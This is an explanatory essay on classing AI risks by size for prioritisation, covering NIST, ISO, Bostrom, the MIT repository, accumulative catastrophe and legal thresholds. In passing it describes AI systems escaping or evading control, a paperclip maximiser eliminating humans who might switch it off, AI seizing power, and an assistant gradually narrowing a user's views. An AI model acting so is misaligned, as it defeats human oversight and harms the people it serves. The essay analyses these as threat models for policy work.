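# Sorting AI risks into large, medium and small to set priorities

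## What it means to sort AI risks by size

To sort artificial intelligence (AI) risks by size, a government, company or funder would list the harms that AI systems, or people using them, might cause or worsen, and class each as small, medium or large. It would then use these classes to decide how much effort each risk gets, who handles it and in what order. A lending algorithm that unfairly turns down some applicants would count as small. Automation that put hundreds of millions of people out of work and destabilised economies would count as medium, and a permanent loss of human control to AI systems as large.

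The scheme is simple and has no single author. There are many similar schemes, and advisers to the US government tried a version of it on environmental problems in 1990.

### Why sort at all

Organisations don't have enough money, staff and attention to address every AI risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency for organisations that build or use AI, notes that nobody can eliminate every incident and failure. An organisation that expects to do so may waste scarce resources and make triage impractical. NIST therefore advises organisations to direct policies and resources according to the assessed level of risk. Where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it says that development and deployment should stop until the risk can be managed. The guide's practical section, NIST's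 *AI RMF Core* (2023), calls on users to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, and to begin measuring with the most significant risks.

NIST advises organisations to triage risks but does not say how much risk to tolerate, so it gives them no cut-offs to use. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard from the international standards body (ISO, 2018), similarly leaves each organisation to set its own criteria for judging which risks matter. Both documents are due for revision. Interest in comparing unlike risks on one scale has, if anything, grown. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance on expressing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can divide resources among them.

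Sorting risks by size can reveal where effort doesn't match seriousness, as it did in US environmental policy. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior managers and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems. According to EPA's summary of *Reducing Risk* (1990), the problems they judged most serious were not necessarily the ones that Congress and the agency had pursued hardest. Official effort had followed public perception. The agency then asked its outside scientific advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to review the exercise, which led to *Reducing Risk*.

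One of the Board's subcommittees sorted threats to nature and human welfare into high, medium and low risk. It ranked habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion and climate change as high because they affected whole regions or the globe, would take a very long time to mitigate and had some irreversible effects. It ranked pesticides and acid deposition as medium, and oil spills and groundwater pollution as low. The subcommittee on human health was more cautious. It named four problems for which the data firmly supported a high ranking, including outdoor air pollution and chemicals in the workplace, but did not divide the rest into medium and low. Both subcommittees warned that they relied on professional judgement because the data were so limited. Unlike the largest AI risks, many of those harms were already happening and could be measured.

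### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Measuring it takes value judgements as well as facts. The EPA Science Advisory Board, for instance, asked whether a health risk to the old is more or less serious than one to infants, and saw no technical way to settle such questions. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens within a stated period. The length of the period matters because a 1 per cent chance each year, if the years are independent, comes to nearly 10 per cent over a decade.

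Expected harm combines the two. For a risk with several possible outcomes, multiply the severity of each outcome by its likelihood and add up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years an AI system running a power grid has a 10 per cent chance of a failure that kills 100 people and a separate 1 per cent chance of one that kills 5,000. The expected harm is 10 + 50 = 60 deaths, and most of it comes from the less likely failure.

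AI risks can be sorted by severity alone or by severity and likelihood together. By severity alone, human extinction is a large risk however improbable it is. If likelihood also counts, a sufficiently improbable extinction scenario might drop a class. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but several of the best-known scales for AI leave out likelihood. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a risk and still label it differently if they use different scales.

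Two further terms, catastrophic and existential, describe risks at the upper end. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very great but recoverable harm, though the numerical threshold varies between schemes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, and includes a permanent dystopia alongside extinction. On that definition, the category depends on whether humanity could recover, not on the death toll. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic if the survivors could rebuild, and a worldwide tyranny that never ended would be existential even if it killed far fewer.

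### Size, priority and sequence

The proposal tends to conflate a risk's size, its priority (how much of the next unit of effort should go to it) and its place in the sequence (what people should do first). These can produce different rankings. A large risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce may deserve less of the next million dollars than a medium one with a cheap and neglected remedy. The best first step may be a modest one, such as setting up a system for reporting incidents, because later work on bigger problems depends on it.

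Even careful writers confuse these questions. NIST writes that an organisation's highest risks "call for the most urgent prioritization", which infers urgency from size. But a high risk that cannot arise for ten years may leave more time to act than a moderate one that arises next spring. The EPA Science Advisory Board first recommends that the agency target the best *opportunities* for reducing risk, by comparing the problems, finding out whether there are cost-effective ways to reduce them, and choosing the most cost-effective. Elsewhere in the same document, the Board says that resources must go to the problems that "pose the greatest risks". These two rules lead to different budgets whenever the greatest risk is also the hardest to reduce.

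ISO separates the questions more consistently by assigning them to different stages. Analysts first work out the level of risk from likelihood and consequences, among other factors. They compare that level with criteria the organisation has already set, and may decide to do nothing further. After that, the organisation chooses a treatment by weighing its benefits against its cost, effort and disadvantages, and sets the order of the work in a treatment plan. A risk can therefore rank high in the analysis and still receive little spending. If no available treatment would change the risk enough, ISO advises recording it and keeping it under review.

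Another option is to skip size and sort directly by one of the other questions. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* mentions that Tonn and Stiefel would classify existential risks by how urgently they need prevention, while Baum and Barrett would measure global catastrophic risks by the expected utility of measures to prevent them. Sorting this way is more closely tied to the decision about priorities, but a risk would change class each time someone found a cheaper remedy, even if the danger itself stayed the same. That is a fair reason to estimate size separately, as long as nobody treats the estimate as the final priority ranking.

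### Bostrom's grid and the AI Risk Spectrum

The best-known relative of the three-size scheme uses two dimensions where the scheme has one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope (the size of the population at risk), its severity (how badly the risk would affect that population) and its probability. He plots scope against severity and leaves probability as a third axis that a reader can imagine rising from the page. His examples for the three narrower scopes are these:

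| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Bostrom calls a harm endurable if it is significant but does not completely ruin quality of life, and crushing if it causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in that quality. He also adds two categories broader in scope than global harms. Trans-generational harms affect many generations, and pan-generational harms affect all or almost all future generations. Existential risks are both crushing and pan-generational.

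Bostrom's "severity" covers only the depth of harm to each person, whereas in risk assessment the word usually also covers the number of people harmed. Holding probability constant, a risk grows more serious as it moves up his grid or to the right, but the grid does not rank a local, crushing harm such as genocide against a global, endurable one such as ozone thinning. Someone who must label both small, medium or large has to decide how many endurable harms add up to one crushing harm, and readers will not be able to tell from the label how they decided.

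In the first version of the grid, in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), the scope axis stopped at "global", and existential risks were in that row. Bostrom also wrote there that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if human action can make it much more or less probable. This makes seriousness depend partly on tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given amount of extra work would remove. The three variables of 2013 leave tractability out. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects to a later version that added "trans-generational" to the scope axis, because personal, local and global describe how far a harm extends in space, while trans-generational describes how far it extends in time. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because a harm to one small community that lasts for centuries has no obvious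 row.

Bostrom separates existential risk from other catastrophes, and he explains why with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He believed most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he himself thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second destroys the whole of the future. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives.

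That calculation depends on an assumption Bostrom states openly, that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. For a reader who counts only people now alive, extinction means the loss of about eight billion lives, less than a millionth of Bostrom's figure, and the two wars differ only by the last hundredth of the population. Such a reader would still call extinction large, but would have much less reason to put it in a separate class.

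In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) propose a scheme made for AI that is closer to small, medium and large. Its levels of severity are meant to help people decide how to use limited resources. Individual and local risks affect particular people or communities. They include self-driving car crashes, biased hiring, leaks of personal data and a failure in a city's traffic system. These harms are already happening, and the AI Incident Database, a public record, documents more than 1,000 cases of harm or near-harm. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Examples include mass unemployment and the collapse of democratic institutions under AI-driven disinformation. Existential risks include extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI systems and a totalitarian regime that nobody can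 remove. Grey and Segerie argue for preventing existential risks because humanity cannot learn from a mistake it does not survive or recover from.

There is a gap between the local and catastrophic levels. Grey and Segerie describe local harms as affecting up to hundreds of thousands of people, while catastrophic harms start at a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million. A cyberattack that cripples one country's finances, which they give as an example of a catastrophe, would fall into this gap for every country except India and China. Another version of the chapter, CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, defines catastrophe more strictly, as a threat to the *survival* of a tenth of the population, which would presumably exclude mass unemployment.

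### Sorting by cause or by date

Other writers sort AI risks by cause. Hendrycks and colleagues use four sources: malicious use, competitive races between companies or states, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs that escape human control. Knowing the source of a risk helps identify remedies, such as restricted access to dangerous models for malicious use, or audits and better information security for accidents. But risks with the same cause can differ greatly in size. Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss both the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, and engineered pandemics that could kill billions. The causes also overlap. Grey and Segerie, who sort by both cause and severity, treat races and accidents as amplifiers of other risks, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. The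 two kinds of sorting work best together, because a remedy suggested by the cause is worth more when the risk is larger.

Sorting by date is more likely to mislead. Kurbalija's *How can we deal with AI risks?*, written just after the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023, sorts risks into short-term, mid-term and long-term. The short-term risks include job losses and fake media. The mid-term risk is that a few companies monopolise AI knowledge, which he thought could happen in 5 to 10 years, and the long-term risks are of extinction. This order also ranks the risks by size and by how poorly they are understood, with the largest and least understood furthest away. But larger risks don't necessarily come later. Kurbalija lists job losses as short-term, while Grey and Segerie consider them catastrophic on a mass scale. Faster progress in AI would also bring an extinction risk nearer without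 making extinction any worse. Dates are better used to decide the order in which to address risks.

### The steps in order

Anyone who adopts the proposal has to decide what counts as one risk, set the cut-offs between large, medium and small, estimate each risk's likelihood and severity, and combine those estimates into a size. Only then can they ask what extra effort would achieve, use the sizes to set priorities, and decide which risks to address first. They will have to revisit the earlier steps when new evidence appears.

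## Deciding what counts as one risk

A list of AI risks could treat AI-enabled fraud as one entry, or list cloned voices, forged invoices and fake romances separately. The choice affects where fraud ranks even though the crimes are the same, so whoever draws up the list influences the ranking before anyone estimates how likely each risk is.

### How splitting changes the ranking

Splitting one risk into several can change its priority. Suppose cyberattacks using AI have an expected harm of 90 units and fraud has 60, so cyberattacks rank first. If someone replaces the cyberattack entry with separate entries for attacks on hospitals, power grids and banks, each with 30 units, fraud ranks first, even though the actual risks haven't changed. If large risks start at 80 units and medium ones at 25, the split also turns one large risk into three medium ones.

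If size depends on severity alone, splitting a risk can increase the number of large risks. An analyst who divides engineered pandemics by pathogen may end up with several large risks instead of one, because each pathogen has much the same worst case. But dividing them by country would make each entry smaller.

An analyst can always split a risk into smaller ones. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), a paper on how AI harms might combine, notes that one could divide disinformation into what is distributed on Monday and what is distributed on Tuesday. Bales objects that this would be neither natural nor useful. Whether a split is useful depends on what the list is for. A bank may want separate entries for cloned voices and forged invoices because different teams deal with them, but a finance ministry setting a single anti-fraud budget may not.

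In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000), Morgan, Florig and colleagues argue that defining the categories requires value choices, which can have important effects on the ranking. For example, a single entry for discrimination could hide a severe harm to a small group among many milder ones. The researchers suggest that most organisations should start from initiating events, or from the pollutants entering the environment, then try several groupings and borrow from each. Konisky compared US projects that ranked environmental risks to health and found that they broadly shared a procedure but differed in many design details, which profoundly affected the results.

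### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Anyone listing AI risks can start with *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its researchers searched for documents that classify AI risks and extracted 1,725 risks from 74 of them, up from 777 risks from 43 taxonomies in an early version. They keep adding to the database.

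Slattery and colleagues began the project partly because writers on AI use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one. A "privacy" risk, for example, might be a model leaking personal details from its training data or a government surveilling people. The team built two classifications to bring the material together. The first records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk occurs before or after the system's release. The second sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains, which now contain 24 subdomains, up from the original 23.

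| Domain | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair discrimination, toxic content |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | 2 | False information, loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks, fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance, loss of human agency |
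| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Power centralisation, competitive dynamics |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Dangerous capabilities, AI pursuing its own goals |

The 24 subdomains are a good check against omissions, because an organisation that copied its list from one typical framework would miss most of them. The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered 8 subdomains on average, and none covered more than 20. Only 7 per cent of the documents covered risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and 3 per cent covered the welfare of AI systems.

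The repository is much less useful for judging how large a risk is. Many of its 1,725 entries describe the same danger in different words, so the number of entries in a subdomain reflects how often people have written about it rather than how harmful it is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or how risks interact.

The subdomains also differ in breadth. One covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups are separate subdomains. In a ranking by expected harm, the broad subdomain has an advantage because it combines the harm from several risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains. The researchers acknowledge that the weapons subdomain covers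 both national weapons programmes and lone actors with off-the-shelf tools, but they kept it whole because finer divisions would have given the experts too much to rate.

### Overlaps and causes

Two entries on the MIT list, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", partly overlap. Saeri and colleagues intend the weapons entry to cover people deliberately using AI to do harm. The capabilities entry is meant for abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause harm through misuse, through an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, or by accident. They accept that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

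Overlap matters most when someone adds entries together. Suppose dangerous capabilities carry 40 units of expected harm and weapons and cyberattacks carry 50, but 20 units come from scenarios that fit both. The two entries add up to 90 units, but the total expected harm is only 70. A safeguard that prevented the shared scenarios would reduce expected harm by 20 units, but an analyst who added up the reductions in each entry would credit it with 40. Slattery and colleagues dealt with this in their database by filing each documented risk under its most relevant subdomain, but a person rating both subdomains could still count the same bioweapon scenario in each.

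Some entries on the list, including "competitive dynamics", "governance failure" and "lack of transparency", are mainly causes of other risks. The repository defines competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Such a race does harm largely by worsening other risks on the list, such as accidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The experts still placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks.

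Causes need a separate list from risks, because listing them together counts some harm twice. Suppose that a race raises the expected harm of cyberattacks from 40 units to 60, and that of losing control of AI systems from 100 to 150. The two risks now total 210 units, 70 of which come from the race. Listing the race as a third risk would count those 70 units again and bring the total to 280. The figure is still useful in a list of causes, because it is the most harm that a successful agreement to end the race could prevent. Grey and Segerie's survey makes this separation, covering races and other amplifiers in a different section from the risks themselves.

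### Describing a risk by its pathway

An alternative is to describe how each risk unfolds instead of giving it a category. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does this for six risks. Each pathway runs from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to a consequence. Four of them are:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
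| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | A model with relevant capabilities | Someone releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Damage to the environment |
| Geopolitical conflict | A destabilised international situation | Almost any trigger | War |

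Pathways help with both problems in the MIT list. A dangerous capability becomes the hazard at the start of a pathway and a biological attack becomes the event, so they no longer count as separate risks. An AI race comes even earlier in the last pathway, where it raises the tension that can lead to war. Pathways also show where someone could intervene. For a biological attack, developers could limit what a model can do, or governments could prepare to contain an outbreak. Gradual loss of control offers fewer chances to act early, because the hazard is a set of abilities that people want. Chin therefore expects most of the work to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

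Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: whether humans, AI systems or both are responsible
- polarity: whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting
- linearity: whether it follows a direct chain or involves feedback and cascades
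- reach: whether it spills over onto people outside the activity
- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect

Some of these labels are debatable. Chin classes the reach of biological attacks as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those involved in the activity, yet most victims of an engineered pandemic would have nothing to do with it. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that each pathway shows only one scenario. The method helps define a risk but doesn't show how large it is, because it gives no probabilities or severities.

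### One incident or the yearly total

Even a well-defined risk can look small or large depending on whether the rating covers one incident or all incidents in a year. If an AI service has one billion users and fraud takes 2,000 dollars from one in 10,000 of them each year, each victim loses 2,000 dollars, but the 100,000 victims together lose 200 million dollars a year.

Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a scale with five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A single fraud incident that loses 2,000 dollars falls in the lowest level, which covers losses under 10,000 dollars. If such incidents add up to 200 million dollars, rating the total puts the same fraud in the fourth level, "severe", which runs from 100 million to 10 billion.

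The likelihood and the severity have to refer to the same thing. Each user has a 0.01 per cent chance of losing 2,000 dollars, so the expected loss is 20 cents per user, or 200 million dollars across a billion users. If an analyst multiplied that 200 million by one user's chance of being a victim, the result would be 20,000 dollars, which is neither one user's expected loss nor the total for all users. In a population this large, some losses are almost certain, and the uncertainty is about how many there will be.

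Total harm is usually the better measure for setting priorities across society, because otherwise any harm spread over many small incidents will rank low. A single dramatic event can seem worse than small harms that add up to more. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service 92 million pounds, according to figures that Bales cites, which is less than one year of losses from the hypothetical fraud. The size of a single incident still matters for other decisions, such as how large an emergency team to keep ready. It also matters to the victims, since 100,000 people may recover from losing 2,000 dollars each more easily than one town could recover from losing 200 million.

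The yearly total can mislead for rare events. An engineered pandemic would cause no deaths in most years and perhaps millions in one, so last year's total would show almost nothing about the risk. Environmental harm, by contrast, offers no incident to rate because, as Chin notes, it builds up continuously and no single event triggers it.

Multiplication also assumes that each incident does the same damage however many came before. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a case where that might not hold. A person repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, and a reviewer who checked it alone would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and make other views harder for them to consider.

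Li and colleagues argue that such harms get too little attention because they have no striking event, their causes are hard to separate and they take a long time to measure. For example, isolation might lead someone to use an assistant more, or using the assistant might make them more isolated. Research on social media provides some evidence that repeated feedback changes behaviour. In one study they cite, people who received positive responses to expressions of moral outrage became more likely to express outrage later. Li and colleagues don't assume that AI has the same effects, and they also cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions. Repeated use is a reason to measure effects over months, and those effects might turn out to be beneficial.

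### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

A more serious difficulty for sorting by size is that small harms might accumulate. If they can combine to cause an existential catastrophe, someone who labels them "small" and gives them no further attention might overlook part of the largest risk.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might slowly erode human influence, cites a similar scenario that Bostrom described in 2002, in which evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or core values. Bostrom thought that this could take a relatively long time but that choices made soon might determine whether it happened.

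Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI system would cause an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard illustration is a system told to make as many paper clips as possible, which takes over the world's resources and eliminates humans because they might switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions would gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock caused an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

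The two hypotheses differ in how harm spreads. In the decisive case, a superintelligence connects to all critical infrastructure, its actions cascade quickly, and each success strengthens it. In the accumulative case, different AI systems affect different parts of society. Their local effects compound, and changes in the economy, politics and security feed back into one another.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2035. AI-generated propaganda and mass surveillance have destroyed trust in the media and public institutions. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, while automated trading makes markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order. Governments preoccupied with crises at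 home fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Bales makes a related argument with more attention to the links between harms. A polycrisis, in this account, is a set of harms that are worse in combination than they would be separately. The argument makes three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact to make matters much worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. For two harms, A and B, the second claim amounts to this:

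harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

Suppose disinformation alone would cause 10 units of harm and a pandemic alone would cause 20. If disinformation led people to ignore health advice, and so made the pandemic 50% worse, the total would be 40 units, not 30. Analysts who assessed each harm separately would miss the extra 10.

Bales proposes four ways AI harms could make society less able to cope with other harms. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience. Wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and so have less reason to prevent it. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

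From there, Bales sees three possible routes to an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain so much power that nobody can remove them. Competition could push institutions to hand most important decisions to AI systems, which might pursue measurable targets such as economic output even when this harms human wellbeing. Or a weakened society could fail to stop AI systems from seizing power, where a healthier one would have succeeded.

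### How strong is the case for accumulation?

Evidence supports some of the individual links. Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin, and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, that connects rising inequality with political instability. At its peaks, the Covid pandemic took up so much of Britain's medical capacity that little was left for anything else. Chin gives the example of the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which interacting trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values. Automated trading had spread through the market over years before prices collapsed within minutes.

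None of these cases shows a chain of AI harms leading to permanent collapse. Share prices rebounded within half an hour in 2010, and health systems survived the pandemic. Evidence for one of the links is also thin, since Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test how the harms might interact, and sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one. Even if that is right, both could be unlikely.

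A sceptic can also point out that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to doubt that a collapse would stay local, but a weaker reason to think the damage would be permanent, because connections also allow regions that escape the worst to help the others rebuild.

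Another objection is that the process is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, since a model that includes it is more realistic and could help people build resilience. But the objection still holds for sorting risks, because a more realistic model doesn't provide a probability, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales offers one.

Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales gives the example of a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, which prevents other harms. Bales sets such cases aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable when looking for dangers, but an estimate of expected harm has to include these cases.

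The scenarios also rely on large harms. Kasirzadeh's imagined 2035 includes new biological weapons and a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents. The grid attack alone would count as a major catastrophe under almost any scheme. Two of Bales's three routes end in permanent concentration of power or an AI takeover, which many lists already include as large risks. Accumulation may make these outcomes more likely, but an analyst who lists it as a separate risk could count them twice.

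Still, the mechanism is plausible, and leaving it out because nobody can yet measure it would be a mistake. The best course is to give catastrophe through combined harms its own entry, which counts only the risk that comes from interaction. Reclassifying every contributing harm as large would be excessive. It is very hard to know how much any one harm adds to the chance of catastrophe. If ending AI-enabled fraud cut the chance of a collapse that kills a billion people by one in ten million, it would save 100 lives in expectation, but if the cut were one in a billion, it would save only one.

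### Rules for drawing up the list

1. Describe each risk as a pathway that names the source, the event and the people harmed. "A criminal clones a relative's voice and persuades a bank customer to send money" is easier to rate than "misuse of voice models".

2. Split an entry when its parts need different remedies or different people to handle them, and keep the entries roughly equal in breadth. If all weapons share one entry, all forms of discrimination probably should too.

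3. File each scenario under one entry and note any others it touches. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks in the same way, so it is worth asking two people to file the same sample separately and rewriting the definitions where they disagree.

4. Put causes in a separate list, with the risks that each one makes worse. A cause that appears beside many risks may be worth tackling even when some of those risks are small.

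5. State the population and the period for every entry, and record both the typical incident and the total.

6. Compare the draft with the 24 MIT subdomains to find omissions, and add an entry for catastrophe through combined harms.

7. Settle the list before anyone sees the ratings, so that nobody can split or merge entries to get a preferred result. Afterwards, regroup the entries in at least one other reasonable way and rank them again. If cyberattacks and fraud change places, as they did in the example with 90 and 60 units, publish both rankings and explain why they differ.

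## Setting the boundaries between small, medium and large

Once the list is final, someone has to divide an enormous range of harm into small, medium and large. A faulty AI diagnosis might kill one patient, while extinction would kill about eight billion people. Existing schemes set their cut-offs very differently. Two US state laws count an event that kills 300 people and does $2 billion of damage as catastrophic, but under a convention that some forecasters use, the threshold is above 600 million deaths.

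### Why cut-offs rise by powers of ten

If an analyst split the range from one death to eight billion into three classes of equal width, the small class would run up to about 2.7 billion deaths. It would include almost every risk on the list and group a single fatal misdiagnosis with a war that killed a quarter of humanity.

The classes are more useful if each covers the same ratio instead of the same number of deaths. Because 2,000 × 2,000 × 2,000 is eight billion, three such classes would run from 1 to 2,000 deaths, from 2,000 to 4 million, and from 4 million to 8 billion. It makes sense to round the cut-offs to powers of ten, since estimates of AI risk are far too rough for the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 to matter.

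Five classes of equal ratio would each span a factor of about 100, with cut-offs near 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million deaths. With three classes, a risk of 3,000 deaths and a risk of 3 million would both be medium, so the label would not help a funder choose between them. Two classes would lose even more detail. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for ranking AI harms, warns that a choice between "minor" and "severe" can miss the difference between a life-threatening misdiagnosis and a slight bias in advertising.

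Finer classes need better estimates. Suppose an estimate could be ten times too high or too low. With five classes, every estimate in the middle three is within about a factor of ten of a cut-off, so the true figure could belong to a neighbouring class. With three classes, if the estimate is between 20,000 and 400,000 deaths, the true figure is still medium. Three classes are therefore reasonable for a rough first sort, provided the analyst records the estimate beside the label.

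### The cut-offs in use

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of the most computationally demanding AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

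- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An earlier draft set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a summary by the California State Assembly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also started with a higher figure, defining "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least 1 billion dollars of damage. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's figures and its three kinds of incident, and does not count falls in share value as property damage. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and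 the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Between drafts, legislators changed how many harms to cover, although the harms themselves had not changed.

OpenAI sets a much higher bar for its own safety decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. These figures may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

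OpenAI also uses the lower figures when it describes how it complies with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes among systemic risks any material contribution to more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of property damage in one incident. It says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) released the document in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore has two cut-offs, and readers need to know which document it is using when it calls a risk severe.

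Two other cut-offs come from research. Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a severity scale whose top level starts above 1 million deaths or at 100 billion dollars. Some forecasters instead reserve "catastrophe" for the death of about a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people.

Suppose an AI agent with no human overseeing it attacks the computers that run a region's hospitals and power supply. The attack kills 300 people, seriously injures nobody else and causes $2 billion in property damage.

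| Scheme | Cut-off | The attack's label |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Catastrophic |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Systemic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Below "severe harm" |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, or $100 billion | "Severe", the fourth of five levels |
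| A tenth of humanity | 800 million deaths | Not catastrophic |

The attack's death toll is six times California's threshold, and its damage is twice the threshold. To count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, it would have to kill about seven times as many people or do a hundred times as much damage. To reach the experts' top level, it would have to kill more than 3,000 times as many people or do 50 times as much damage.

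These differences partly reflect what happens when a risk crosses each cut-off. In California, large developers must publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state. Those duties are light enough to justify a low cut-off. OpenAI's framework can require the company to withhold a model until it has adequate safeguards, so a higher cut-off is easier to defend. The company also has a commercial interest in a cut-off that few risks reach. Forecasters who use the 800-million figure are interested in threats to civilisation, so regional disasters are not relevant to them.

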